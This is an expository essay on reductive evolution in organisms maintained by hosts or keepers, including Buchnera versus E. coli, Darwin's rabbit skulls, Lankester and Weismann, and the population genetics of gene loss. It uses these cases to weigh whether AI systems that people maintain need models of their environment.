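# Reductive evolution in organisms kept by hosts or keepers, and what it implies for AI systems

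## The inference from kept organisms to AI

In reductive evolution, a lineage loses genes, organs or capacities its ancestors had. It is common in organisms that depend on a host or keeper for food, shelter or protection, such as parasites, farm animals, laboratory cultures and bacteria that live inside insects. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that living things model their surroundings because they have to keep themselves alive. AI systems do not have to, since people supply their power, hardware and repairs. If organisms lose senses and brain tissue once something else looks after them, an AI system that people look after may not need a rich model of the world either.

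Two related bacteria illustrate this kind of loss. *Escherichia coli* lives in the gut, among other places, and has to use whatever sugars are available. When glucose is absent and lactose is plentiful, the cell takes in lactose and converts some of it into a similar molecule, allolactose. Allolactose attaches to LacI, a protein that sits on the DNA and blocks the lactose-digesting genes, and causes it to release the DNA. Another protein, CRP, responds to the lack of glucose and helps turn the genes on. Femerling, Gama-Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory Systems and Transcriptional Regulation in Escherichia coli*, counted 221 proteins that switch genes on or off and have at least one experimentally identified target. *Metabolic Regulation of a Bacterial Cell System* also counts 28 sensor proteins in *E. coli* that pass signals to 29 partner switches.

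*Buchnera aphidicola* shares an ancestor with *E. coli* but has spent some 150 to 200 million years inside the cells of aphids, small insects that suck plant sap. It is an obligate endosymbiont, an organism that lives inside another and cannot live outside it. It has about 580 genes, compared with *E. coli*'s 4,500. Brinza, Calevro and Charles (2013), in *Genomic analysis of the regulatory elements*, searched the genomes of five strains and found hardly any switches for specific genes and no paired sensors. *Consequences of reductive evolution for gene expression in an obligate endosymbiont* (2003) reports that *Buchnera* still carried more than 20 of *E. coli*'s heat-stress genes, but only five changed their activity after nearly lethal heat, and those only modestly.

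*Buchnera* has kept most of the genes for making essential amino acids, which it supplies to the aphid. Supplying them is its retained task, meaning what a maintained organism or system must still do well to be kept or copied. The bacterium also still responds somewhat to the aphid's diet. It has small RNAs, short molecules that adjust a gene's output after the cell has copied the gene. Thairu and Hansen (2019), in *Changes in Aphid Host Plant Diet Influence the Small-RNA Expression Profiles*, found that the amounts of some of these small RNAs change with the plant the aphid feeds on.

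### The self-maintenance argument and its converse

One explanation for why a free-living cell needs so much machinery is that it has to keep itself alive. Food runs out, temperatures change, poisons arrive, and an organism that responds only after the damage is done may not survive. It does better if it can anticipate these changes. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument that also covers machines in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They argue that to stay intact for long, an agent must predict the results of its actions over several timescales, which takes a sophisticated model of the world if the environment is complicated or changes fast. They think current AI copes badly with unfamiliar situations partly because it does not face such threats to its survival. Other writers have turned versions of the argument into theorems.

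Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses "model" broadly, for any process in an organism that works in relation to the projected outcomes of its actions. Even a bacterium swimming towards food has a predictive model under this definition. A narrower definition is more useful for comparing organisms with AI. An environmental model is internal structure that tracks how a system's surroundings behave and lets the system anticipate them, not just register their present state. For example, a commuter who leaves early because rain slows traffic is using an environmental model.

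The converse concerns systems under external maintenance, meaning that a host or keeper supplies what they need to go on existing. For captive animals, *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* lists food, climate control, the exclusion of predators and veterinary care. For an AI system, the list would include electricity, cooling and replacement parts. Jaeger comes close to the converse when he argues that an algorithm, whose goals and environment come from outside, "does not really have a model of the world". On his view, it is only a model of something, such as language or traffic. Pezzulo (2024), in *Generating meaning*, argues more mildly that generative AI does learn models, but passive ones, while a living thing constantly tests its own by acting to stay alive.

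External maintenance comes in degrees. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents built on language models a budget, charged them for each call to the model and treated running out of money as death. The agents were supposed to earn the money they needed to keep running, and the paper reports a first outside income. But people still opened accounts for them, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested. The agents maintain themselves more than an ordinary chatbot does, but much less than a bacterium does.

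Even if the original argument is right that everything that maintains itself must model its surroundings, it does not follow that a system people maintain completely has no need to. Someone who sails alone across an ocean has to understand the weather, but so does a forecaster who goes home every evening to a warm house, because the job requires it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in the control theory paper *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that whenever a system can keep something within set bounds, an observer can consistently interpret it as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them. This applies both to an organism that regulates its own temperature and to a thermostat that regulates a room. The beliefs may be trivial, however. A doorstop does its job with beliefs that never change, whereas a detective has to revise a picture of the case with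 every clue. For Virgo and colleagues, the difference lies in how closely the system's internal state and its surroundings depend on each other while it does the job. It does not depend on who supports the system. The theorem also weakens the original argument a little, because in an easy enough world something could in principle maintain itself with almost no model.

*Naturalism and teleology* (Godfrey-Smith, 1996) gives a rival account of what minds are for. Its environmental complexity thesis holds that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with a complex environment. If complexity creates the need, then an AI system that has to deal with a complicated world needs a model, regardless of who supplies its electricity.

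The converse therefore needs its own evidence, and kept organisms are a possible source. In the best cases, we can compare two lineages that share an ancestor, only one of which came to be maintained by a host or keeper. This comparison would isolate the effect of maintenance if nothing else had changed.

### What else changes

A host or keeper may take over the work of keeping an organism alive, but that is seldom the only change. A move into a host, a cave or a flask can also reduce the variety of conditions the organism meets, or the information it gets from one of its senses. Either of these could make a sense useless to an animal that still has to feed and defend itself.

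In *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths model when an organism benefits from using information. Their example is a jellyfish that can either swim briskly all the time, in case a predator is near, or grow touch receptors and flee only when something touches it. The receptors save energy when no predator is near, but they sometimes miss a real predator and take a lot of energy to run (a blowfly's retina uses 8% of the fly's energy). Using information is therefore worthwhile only if different situations call for different actions, the cues are reliable enough, and the sensor doesn't use too much energy. Constant swimming is better if predators are always around or if the cues are mostly noise, and either can be true when no keeper is feeding the jellyfish.

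Bacterial genomes seem to fit the emphasis on variety. Lyon writes in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* that microbiologists treat the number of signalling proteins in a genome as a sign of how complex the organism's surroundings are, but that the number does not always reliably indicate how complex the organism's behaviour is.

The biological cases differ in what changed for the organism. For *Buchnera*, nearly everything did. The aphid feeds it, conditions inside the insect's cells are fairly steady, and few outside signals reach it. A cave fish still has to find its own food, but it lost the information its eyes provided in the light. Bacteria in a laboratory flask are often fed regularly and kept in very uniform conditions. Many parasites live off a host but still have to find the next one and survive its immune system. Farm animals are fed and protected,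 but they can see and hear as much as before and have to deal with people.

AI systems match none of these cases well. People maintain them, but a public chatbot receives a very wide range of requests, and its training supplies a great deal of information about the world. If steady conditions or missing information caused most of the losses in nature, those losses are weak evidence about such a system, even if people maintain it completely.

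### Losing a capacity, keeping it unused, and never having it

An organism or AI system may show no sign of a capacity because the capacity never developed, because the lineage lost it, or because it is present but idle. These cases can produce the same behaviour, which makes them hard to tell apart from the outside. Similarly, a person who goes all day without speaking Russian may never have learned it, may have forgotten it after emigrating, or may remember it perfectly but have nobody to speak it to.

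In organisms, loss often begins with relaxed selection, the weakening or end of natural selection that used to preserve a trait. Domestic geese no longer depend on flight, and biologists propose that this explains the many protein-altering mutations in their oxygen-transport genes, according to *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals*. The geese are under weaker purifying selection, which removes harmful mutations and so keeps genes working. Purifying selection still protects *Buchnera*'s amino-acid genes, because a bacterium that stopped making amino acids would harm the aphid it lives in. Where purifying selection stops, mutations build up and may leave a pseudogene, a gene that mutation has disabled but biologists can still recognise in the genome. One of the five *Buchnera* strains has a pseudogene in place of *metR*, a switch for making the amino acid methionine. Another strain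 has the gene intact, and Brinza and colleagues found no trace of it in the other three.

Genes can also disappear through genetic drift, which is change in gene frequencies by chance. Drift is strongest in small populations. If the few animals that found a herd happen to carry a faulty gene, the fault may spread to all their descendants. Because a head count can badly understate drift, biologists use the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would show as much drift as the real one. A herd of a thousand cows and five bulls drifts about as much as an ideal herd of twenty. Endosymbionts probably have small effective populations, because only some of them get through each round of the host's reproduction, and *In silico experimental evolution* connects this with weaker selection on genes that are not essential. This matters for the inference to AI because a bacterium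 can lose a helpful gene through drift, so the loss alone does not show that it had no need of the gene.

Unused capacities can persist for a long time. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* explains that a trait is more likely to be lost when selection acts against it than when selection merely stops favouring it, and that a behaviour that barely reduces fitness may linger for many generations. In *What are the costs of learning?*, researchers bred parasitoid wasps for fast learning over ten generations. They then stopped selecting in one of the lines, and 22 generations later its wasps still learned better than wasps whose ancestors had never been selected for fast learning. That is a very short time in evolution, but the result is a reason not to assume that unused traits disappear quickly.

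A new neural network has no model of the world to lose, so for AI the converse is mostly a claim that rich models never develop. Most of the biological evidence is about loss, and it bears more directly on the narrower question of whether a system that already has a model of the world would keep it through further training that did not use it.

### Senses and models

Sensing capacity means the receptors, sense organs and signalling genes through which an organism registers its surroundings, such as the light-sensitive cells of an eye. An organism can lose sensing capacity and still keep a model of its environment. A person who goes blind, for example, still knows where the stairs are. Most of the biological evidence consists of missing genes, shrunken eyes and smaller brains. Missing receptors are good evidence of lost sensing but weak evidence about models. For brains, researchers usually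 compare relative size, meaning brain size compared with what is expected for the animal's body size. They cannot tell from a drop in relative brain size alone whether an animal senses less, predicts less, or does neither.

Bacteria provide a clearer example of losing a model. *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* describes how *E. coli* moving through the human gut meets lactose first and maltose about three hours later. Lactose also switches on genes for digesting maltose, so the cell is ready when the maltose comes. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, showed that this kind of preparation improves fitness when the later stimulus arrives. When they repeatedly exposed strains to the first stimulus without the second, the strains lost the anticipatory response, which is a link between one event and the next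 rather than the ability to detect either sugar. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* describes a similar case. *E. coli* normally responds to heat as if low oxygen were also on its way, as it would be on entering a mammal's gut, but cultures repeatedly exposed to heat with plenty of oxygen lost this link.

Laboratory workers maintained all these cultures, so maintenance alone looks like a poor explanation of what they lost. The old sequence of events had gone, and *Biological Prescience* observes that an unchanging environment contains nothing to anticipate. A keeper can also introduce a sequence. In *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, researchers alternated the conditions of their cultures for about 850 generations, and the bacteria evolved to prepare for the next condition. Simulated microbes in *Trusting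 the hand that feeds* evolved to fit the timetable on which fresh food arrived. They are a weaker example of an environmental model, because sometimes the population as a whole fit the timetable although no individual cell predicted it. The *E. coli* result is harder to reconcile with the converse, because those bacteria gained anticipation while people were maintaining them.

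## Early explanations of lost organs, 1859 to 1970

Researchers can now watch bacteria lose a response in the laboratory, but nineteenth-century naturalists could study only the results of loss, such as blind cave animals, wingless island beetles and parasites with hardly any organs. They disagreed about the cause, and their explanations still shape how biologists interpret such cases.

### Darwin on disuse

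In 1859 Charles Darwin explained some of these losses by natural selection. Many beetles on the island of Madeira have reduced wings, and he thought beetles that seldom flew were less likely to be blown out to sea. He also thought burrowing animals might benefit from small, covered eyes, because frequent inflammation of the eyes would harm them and they hardly need to see. He kept a blind tuco-tuco, a burrowing South American rodent, and dissection suggested that an inflamed inner eyelid had caused its blindness.

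This explanation didn't seem to work for cave animals. Darwin could not see how a useless eye would harm an animal that lives in the dark, so he attributed the loss of their eyes wholly to disuse. He believed that an unused organ shrinks, as a muscle does, and that the animal's young inherit some of the shrinkage. Some cave crabs had lost their eyes but kept their eyestalks, which he compared to a telescope stand without the telescope. By the 1872 edition of his book, he was slightly more cautious and wrote only that disuse may account for the loss.

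Darwin also looked for the effects of disuse in domestic animals, and in 1868 he published measurements of rabbit skulls. He filled each skull with small lead shot and weighed the shot to estimate brain size. Four large lop-eared rabbits weighed on average 2.47 times as much as four wild ones, but their skulls held only 1.15 times as much shot.

He did not expect a rabbit of twice the weight to have twice the brain, because a small animal has to use its senses and instincts as much as a large one, so he calculated what each skull should hold for its length. His standard was a wild rabbit from Kent with a skull 3.15 inches long that held 972 grains of shot, or about 63 grams. Other wild skulls of the same length held slightly more, so using this one made the shortfalls he found smaller. The table gives some of his figures, with each shortfall as a percentage of the capacity he expected.

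| Rabbit | Skull length (inches) | Capacity (grains of shot) | Expected capacity | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild, Kent | 3.15 | 972 | (standard) | (standard) |
| Himalayan | 3.50 | 963 | 1,080 | 11% |
| Moscow | 3.25 | 803 | 1,002 | 20% |
| Angora | 3.50 | 697 | 1,080 | 35% |
| Seven large lop-eared (average) | 4.11 | 1,136 | 1,268 | 10% |

Darwin wrote that the Angora rabbit's skull held only half of what it should have, but by his own figures it held about 65%. He had divided the shortfall by the actual capacity instead of the expected one. He measured only one Angora, which he had kept while it was alive and thought neither unhealthy nor stupid. The result surprised him so much that he repeated the measurements.

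Darwin's best evidence that domestic rabbits have reduced brains comes from the Himalayan, Moscow and Angora breeds, which were little larger than wild rabbits but had less room in their skulls for the brain. Lop-eared rabbits are much larger than wild ones, so their shortfall depends on how much the brain is expected to grow with the body. Modern measurements of domestic animals have the same problem.

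Darwin concluded that the brains of rabbits confined for generations had suffered from lack of exercise, because the animals had not had to escape danger or search for food. The skulls are consistent with this, but they cannot show that disuse was the cause. A hutch-raised rabbit differs from a wild one in upbringing as well as ancestry, so some of the difference could have arisen during each animal's life. Breeders had also been selecting rabbits for their size and ears. Feral rabbits gave mixed results. One from Sandon Park, descended from a domestic breed, had a skull that held 977 grains, as much as a wild rabbit's. Three from the island of Porto Santo had skulls of similar length that held from 756 to 893 grains, and Darwin admitted he could not explain the variation.

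### Lankester on degeneration

In *Degeneration* (1880), the British zoologist E. Ray Lankester argued that natural selection can make animals simpler. Most naturalists of the time accepted this for parasites, but assumed that evolution either made other animals more elaborate or left them as they were. Lankester thought simplification had happened much more widely.

Lankester wrote that once an animal has secured a parasitic life, "away go legs, jaws, eyes, and ears". His most extreme example was *Sacculina*, a parasitic barnacle that lives on crabs. It hatches as a nauplius, a tiny swimming larva with three pairs of limbs. Some shrimps start life in the same form and then grow more limbs and a jointed body. *Sacculina* instead attaches itself to a crab and becomes a bag of eggs, with root-like threads that draw food from the crab's body.

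The larva shows that *Sacculina* is a crustacean, the group that includes crabs and shrimps. Before naturalists knew the larvae of ordinary barnacles, they classed barnacles with mussels and snails. Every generation of *Sacculina* still grows limbs and swims before it attaches to a crab, so the species must have kept the genes the larva needs for this, even though the adult has no legs.

Lankester used "degeneration" only for animals that are, on the whole, fitted for less complex dealings with their surroundings than their ancestors were, even if one of their organs has become more elaborate. This excluded lizards that have lost their legs but are otherwise much like other lizards. He also excluded the axolotl, a Mexican salamander that breeds while it still has the gills of a larva, because it never develops an adult form to lose, though the right treatment can still turn it into a land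 salamander. He did include the sea squirt, which starts life as a tadpole with a tail, an eye and a fairly large nervous system, then breaks most of this down after it settles on a rock. Lankester compared the axolotl to someone who stays childish for life, and the sea squirt to someone declining in old age.

### Easy living or uniform conditions

Lankester made two claims about why animals degenerate, and he did not distinguish between them. The easy-living claim is that animals tend to degenerate when new conditions make food and safety very easy to obtain. He compared such animals to a healthy, active man who suddenly comes into a fortune. The uniform-conditions claim is part of his definition of degeneration as a gradual change that adapts an organism to "less varied and less complex conditions of life".

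For a parasite inside a host, both claims may predict the same thing, because the host feeds it and shields it from changes outside. The predictions differ for other animals. A sheepdog gets its food and shelter from a farmer but must still deal with sheep, weather and strangers. The easy-living claim predicts that its abilities will decline, but the uniform-conditions claim does not. Cave fish are the reverse case, since they feed themselves in surroundings that vary less. Researchers can test the claims separately if they find enough cases like these. The converse argument about AI needs something like the easy-living claim.

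Lankester's own examples do not settle the matter. He listed parasitism, a fixed position, plant-like feeding and extreme smallness as conditions that lead to degeneration, and admitted that they overlap. An ordinary barnacle glued to a piece of wood has no host and has to kick floating food towards its mouth with its legs, but it does not have to search for the food, so it may still fit the easy-living claim. Some green flatworms make food from sunlight, as plants do, and have simpler guts and organs of movement than their relatives. They fit the easy-living claim better, because Lankester did not argue that their surroundings had become less varied.

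As Lankester stated it, the uniform-conditions claim is also true by definition, because he defined degeneration as adaptation to less varied conditions. A test would have to measure the loss and the variety of the surroundings separately. Lankester also thought that biologists could assume degeneration in any group with habits he believed caused it, even without evidence from a larva, and he applied this to sponges, corals and starfish. Groups classed as degenerate on that assumption cannot count as evidence that the habits cause degeneration.

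### Degeneration in people

Lankester thought that the same could happen to people. He doubted that modern Europeans reasoned better than the ancient Greeks, and feared that they were drifting towards the condition of "intellectual Barnacles or Ascidians" (ascidians are sea squirts), comfortable but ignorant. He proposed science as the remedy. He also described several living peoples, including the San of southern Africa and Aboriginal Australians, as fallen from more cultivated ancestors. This claim reflected the racial ranking of his day, and he offered no measurements to support it. His human examples also fail to distinguish evolution from changes in a person or a society, such as a man growing lazy after inheriting money or the decline of Rome.

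H. G. Wells turned the idea into fiction. *The Beast Within* (McNabb, 2015) places *The Time Machine* and *The Island of Doctor Moreau* among the scientific debates of the 1890s about where human evolution was heading. In *The Time Machine*, a traveller to the distant future meets the Eloi, who live above ground and are pretty, idle and feeble. The Morlocks live below ground, tend the machines and seem to feed and clothe the Eloi, whom they also eat. The traveller reasons that intelligence exists only where animals have to cope with change and a wide range of dangers, and that a perfectly secure life removed the need for it. He attributes the difference between the kept Eloi and their keepers partly to their work, since he thinks the Morlocks kept a little more initiative because machinery still needs some thought. Wells stated the hypothesis clearly, but his story is not evidence for it.

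### Weismann's replacement for disuse

In 1883 the German zoologist August Weismann rejected the mechanism behind Darwin's account of disuse. He held that the cells that become eggs and sperm stay separate from the rest of the body, so offspring do not inherit changes the body undergoes during life, such as the effects of a pianist's practice. He thought the supposed cases of such inheritance were poorly documented. In one, a cow lost its left horn to an infection and later had two calves with a stunted left horn, but nobody could rule out that the cow had been born with a defect.

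Weismann therefore needed another explanation for blind cave animals. He pointed out that natural selection maintains good organs as well as producing them. Birds of prey keep their sharp sight because those with slightly weaker eyes go hungry and leave fewer young. If a species of hawk lived in complete darkness, the birds with weak eyes would do as well as the rest and would pass on their weak eyes. Over the generations, average eyesight would worsen. He called this condition panmixia, meaning that every individual can breed, whatever the state of the organ. It is close to what biologists now call relaxed selection.

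He used the olm, a blind amphibian from caves in what is now Slovenia, to argue against inherited disuse. If an organ shrinks a good deal during one life without use, and the young inherit the effect, then thousands of generations in the dark should have removed the olm's eyes completely. But it still has small eyes under its skin. He also argued from instinct. A queen bee makes only one mating flight in her life, so she cannot practise the complicated behaviour it requires or pass on the results of practice to her descendants.

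However, Weismann's account does not explain why an organ would keep deteriorating after selection stops. Suppose that the eyes of newly hatched hawks average 9 on some scale, and that selection removes the hawks with the worst eyes, so that the surviving adults average 10. If selection stops, the adult average falls to 9. There is no reason for it to fall further unless new variation tends to make eyes worse. Genetics later showed that it does, because a random change to a working gene is much more likely to damage it than to improve it.

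Weismann thought that panmixia alone could not make an organ disappear. A useless organ still takes up space and food that other organs could use, so he expected selection to keep favouring animals in which it was smaller, until it was gone.

### Three routes to loss

Biologists now usually explain a loss by one or more of three routes.

The route to organ loss closest to Weismann's panmixia is the accumulation of neutral mutations, which make no difference to survival or reproduction. Once an organ no longer matters, a mutation that disables one of its genes is neutral and may spread through the population by genetic drift.

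A trait can also be lost because losing it is helpful. A mutation that disables the trait benefits its carriers if they use less energy or avoid some other harm, such as the eye infections of the burrowing rodents Darwin described. Blowfly retinas use a lot of energy, so blowflies living in the dark could save a good deal of it by losing them.

A trait can also disappear as a side effect of selection on a different trait. Many genes affect several parts of the body, and Darwin already knew from breeders that a change in one part often brings changes in others. Breeders of tumbler pigeons, which are named for the somersaults they turn in flight, produced a short-faced kind with a tiny beak. Darwin reported that these birds had almost lost the ability to tumble. The loss may have been a side effect of their new shape, or breeders may have stopped caring whether the birds tumbled, which would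 make it a case of relaxed selection. It is impossible to tell which from the birds' appearance. The same question arises with cave fish, and geneticists have been able to study the genes involved in that case.

The way a trait was lost affects what its loss shows about its usefulness. Loss through neutral mutations suggests that the trait had become useless, or nearly so. Loss because it saved resources suggests that the trait used more resources than its benefits justified. If an animal lost a trait as a side effect of gaining something else, the trait may still have been useful, but less useful than what the animal gained.

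### How long a loss takes

By 1970 population geneticists could estimate the rates of loss through neutral mutations and through saving. In a diploid population, each individual has two copies of every gene, so N individuals have 2N copies of a given gene. If mutation disables each copy with probability u per generation, about 2Nu newly disabled copies appear in every generation. Most soon disappear because their carriers happen not to pass them on. Occasionally, one spreads until it has replaced every working copy, which geneticists call fixation.

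If the gene no longer matters, each of the 2N copies has the same chance of being the one from which all later copies descend. That chance is 1/(2N). Disabling mutations therefore fix at the rate

2Nu × 1/(2N) = u.

Population size does not affect the rate at which disabled copies take over, because a larger population produces more of them but each has a smaller chance of taking over. Motoo Kimura made this result famous in 1968, when he proposed that most evolutionary change in molecules is neutral.

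Now suppose that the gene's product is a waste of energy, and that carriers of one disabled copy leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as individuals without one. J. B. S. Haldane had shown in 1927 that a single new mutation with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of fixing. With an advantage of 0.001, for example, it still disappears about 998 times out of 1,000. The rate is then approximately

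2Nu × 2s = 4Nsu.

With u = 10⁻⁶, N = 10,000 and s = 0.001, the neutral rate averages one fixation per 1,000,000 generations. With the small advantage, the rate is 4 × 10,000 × 0.001 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.00004 per generation, which is one every 25,000 generations. An advantage of a tenth of a percent therefore makes the loss 40 times faster. In a population of 100,000, the average wait would still be a million generations without the advantage, but 2,500 with it.

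These figures are the average waits until a mutation that will eventually take over first appears. Its spread then takes about 4N more generations if it is neutral, or 40,000 here, and several thousand if it is advantageous. The formula for saving also assumes that disabling one copy of the gene is enough to save something. If one working copy still builds the whole organ, as often happens, the loss takes longer.

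But an eye depends on many genes. If 100 of them have no use outside the eye, and mutation disables each at the same rate, then a neutral mutation that will eventually fix arises in one of them about every 10,000 generations. The eye can therefore begin to decay long before any particular gene is likely to fail. A gene that the animal also needs elsewhere is better protected, because disabling it does harm even when the eye is useless.

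### Losing a gene that still helps

The same mathematics shows how a population can lose a gene that is still useful. Let s now be the gene's benefit, so that a carrier of one disabled copy leaves a fraction s fewer offspring. N should now be the effective population size. Kimura's general formula for the chance of fixation implies that disabling mutations fix at the neutral rate multiplied by

4Ns / (e^(4Ns) − 1),

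where e is about 2.718. The table applies this to a gene with a benefit of 0.001, again with u = 10⁻⁶.

| Effective population size | 4Ns | Rate of loss, compared with a useless gene | Average wait (generations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | practically zero | effectively forever |
| 1,000 | 4 | 7% | 13 million |
| 100 | 0.4 | 81% | 1.2 million |
| 20 | 0.08 | 96% | 1.04 million |

The gene is equally useful in every row. Selection protects it almost perfectly in a population with an effective size of 10,000, but a population with an effective size of 20, such as the herd of a thousand cows and five bulls, loses it almost as easily as if the gene had no effect.

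Small populations have this problem because drift works quickly in them. With an effective size of 100, drift typically fixes or eliminates a variant within a few hundred generations, so a benefit of 0.1% has little time to add up. Similarly, 100 tosses are too few to show that a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time. As a rule of thumb, selection cannot preserve a gene if its benefit is much smaller than the inverse of the effective population size, which is 1% for an effective size of 100.

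Bacteria usually have one copy of each gene, so 2 replaces 4 in these formulas, but the same rule of thumb applies. Endosymbionts that rarely exchange genes with one another also face Muller's ratchet, a build-up of harmful mutations that they cannot easily reverse.

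## Gene loss in bacteria that live inside insects, 1996 to 2026

By the 1990s biologists could sequence genes from bacteria that nobody could grow in a laboratory, which let them look directly for the effects of drift in endosymbionts. In 1996 Nancy Moran published evidence that purifying selection is less effective in *Buchnera* and several other endosymbionts than in free-living bacteria. If she was right, these bacteria may have lost some genes that were still useful because selection was too weak to preserve them.

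### Moran's evidence

Some mutations in a gene change the protein it codes for, while others are silent because the altered DNA still codes for the same amino acid. A lineage that mutates faster should accumulate more of both. Weaker purifying selection should mainly add mutations that change proteins, because selection usually removes those.

Moran compared genes from five endosymbionts with the same genes in free-living bacteria. The endosymbionts' genes had changed faster, and most of the extra change came from mutations that altered the proteins. Selection for a different DNA composition could not explain this, because it would have affected silent mutations too. The bacteria still used the genes, so disuse could not explain it either. *Buchnera* also makes unusually large amounts of GroEL, a protein that helps other proteins fold, and she suggested that this compensates for proteins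 that mutation has made unstable.

In an interview with Sridhar for *Revisiting Moran 1996* (2019), Moran recalled that her collaborator Paul Baumann was sceptical because the partnership between aphids and *Buchnera* seemed to work well. Some geneticists later argued that a higher mutation rate explains most of the speed-up in evolution, although they could not rule out weaker selection. Moran had used every case she could find in the public gene database at the time, but there were not many. She told Sridhar that biologists have since found the same pattern in dozens of endosymbionts, often from whole genomes.

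### How Muller's ratchet works

Moran attributed the damage to Muller's ratchet. Suppose that each new cell acquires on average U harmful mutations, and that each mutation reduces the number of its descendants by a fraction s. Mutation keeps adding faults and selection keeps removing them, until the average cell carries U/s faults. Some cells carry more than this and some fewer. In a population of N cells, the expected number with no faults at all is

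n₀ = N·exp(−U/s).

With U = 0.1 and s = 0.02, the average cell has five faults, and only about 0.7% of cells have none. That is about 67 cells in a population of 10,000, but fewer than one (0.67) in a population of 100.

If the fault-free cells all happen to die without descendants, the best remaining cells have one fault each, and a population that never exchanges genes has practically no way to produce fault-free cells again. Cells that exchange genes can repair the loss, just as two copies of a book with different pages missing can make one complete copy. Without that exchange, the cells with one fault will eventually die out by chance as well, and the ratchet will turn again. It turns slowly when the best group has 67 cells and almost continuously when that group is usually empty.

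Drift and the ratchet are easy to confuse, and Moran told Sridhar that some population geneticists had objected to her "muddiness" about the difference. Drift can spread a harmful mutation through any small population. The ratchet also requires that the population cannot recombine its genes, so a group of cells that is lost cannot be recovered.

The formula also suggests why the decay may slow. A smaller genome has fewer places where a harmful mutation can occur, so U should fall as genes disappear, unless the bacterium has also lost the genes that repair its DNA. If U fell from 0.1 to 0.02, a population of 100 would have about 37 fault-free cells. Selection among the insects also slows the decay, because an aphid whose bacteria work badly has fewer young. *Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria* (2024) describes the large populations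 of host insects as one possible reason these partnerships have lasted hundreds of millions of years.

### From capture to near-stability

The process begins when an insect acquires a bacterium that can live elsewhere. Medina Munoz, Spencer and colleagues (2020), in *Quorum sensing sets the stage for the establishment and vertical transmission*, infected tsetse flies with *Sodalis praecaptivus*, a free-living relative of several insect endosymbionts. This bacterium uses quorum sensing, in which cells sense how crowded they are by releasing a chemical and responding to its concentration. Mutants without the quorum-sensing genes failed to restrain their virulence, and fewer of the flies infected with them survived. Quorum sensing therefore helps a bacterium establish itself in a host without killing it.

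Once insect mothers pass the bacteria to their offspring, each transmission is a bottleneck that keeps the bacteria's effective population small. Because the bacteria live inside one family of insects, they also have few other bacteria to exchange genes with. Selection relaxes at about the same time, because the host now supplies things that the bacteria used to find or make.

*Sodalis glossinidius*, which lives in tsetse flies, is still at an early stage of gene loss. Its genome has about 4.2 million bases (the letters of DNA), close to the 4.6 million of a free-living relative, but many of its genes are pseudogenes. In young endosymbionts, mobile elements often add to the damage. These stretches of DNA can copy themselves into new places, disabling any gene they land in. Two copies of the same element can also pair up by mistake, and the cell may then lose the DNA between them.

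Disabled genes gradually disappear because deletions remove more bacterial DNA than insertions add. *Chance and necessity in the genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria of insects* (Sabater-Muñoz, Toft and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate that *Buchnera* loses 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ bases per site per year. At this rate, a stretch of DNA that selection did not protect would shrink by half in about 24 million years, and only about 1% would remain after 150 million years. A gene still intact in *Buchnera* is therefore very likely to have been useful for most of that time. A missing gene was not necessarily useless, because drift can remove useful genes too.

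Eventually the losses nearly stop. Santos-Garcia, Vargas-Chavez and colleagues (2015), in *Genome Evolution in the Primary Endosymbiont of Whiteflies*, found that *Portiera*, which lives in whiteflies, had kept almost the same genes in the same order for more than 125 million years, except in one lineage. *Buchnera* strains have been similarly stable. By this stage, losing almost any remaining gene would harm the bacterium or its host.

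### Fewer genes and far fewer switches

Galperin (2005), in *A census of membrane-bound and intracellular signal transduction proteins in bacteria*, counted sensors and other signalling proteins in 167 species of bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms that look much like bacteria). The number grew roughly as the square of genome size, so a genome twice as large had about four times as many. Parasites that live in stable conditions inside a host had few or none of these proteins.

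Having few sensors does not require a keeper, though. *Sulfolobus solfataricus*, an archaeon that lives in hot acid, makes 2,977 proteins, and Galperin counted only nine of them as signalling proteins. *Mannheimia succiniproducens* has seven, and it lives in the rumen, the first chamber of a cow's stomach, which is warm, steady and full of food. *Wolinella succinogenes* also lives in the rumen, but it had more signalling proteins for its genome size than any other species in the census. Steady conditions therefore seem to allow a bacterium to have few sensors without making it lose the ones it has.

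Galperin did not count single-protein switches, such as LacI, which controls lactose digestion in *E. coli*. *Increments and Duplication Events of Enzymes and Transcription Factors* counted proteins that attach to DNA and switch genes on or off, and found that their number grows as the number of genes to the power 1.80, slightly more slowly than the square.

*Buchnera* has about an eighth as many genes as *E. coli*. If the number of switches grows as the square of the number of genes, *Buchnera* should have about 1/64 as many switches as *E. coli*. *E. coli* has at least 221, so *Buchnera* should have three or four. The fitted curve gives about four for a bacterium with 580 genes.

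The real number depends on what counts as a switch. Brinza and colleagues listed 18 regulatory proteins in the *Buchnera* strain from pea aphids:

| Type of regulatory protein | Number | What they do in *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| Specific switches | 3 | Control one gene or a few |
| Proteins that shape or pack DNA | 7 | Affect many genes at once |
| Proteins that may bind both DNA and RNA | 4 | Adjust gene output in several ways |
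| Sigma factors | 2 | Help the cell start copying genes |
| Possible switches | 2 | Mostly unknown |

The number of specific switches in *Buchnera*, three, is close to the prediction, but all three are enzymes that also have other functions, and *Buchnera* has lost most of the genes they control in *E. coli*. If the DNA-packing proteins also count as switches, *Buchnera* has more than the curve predicts.

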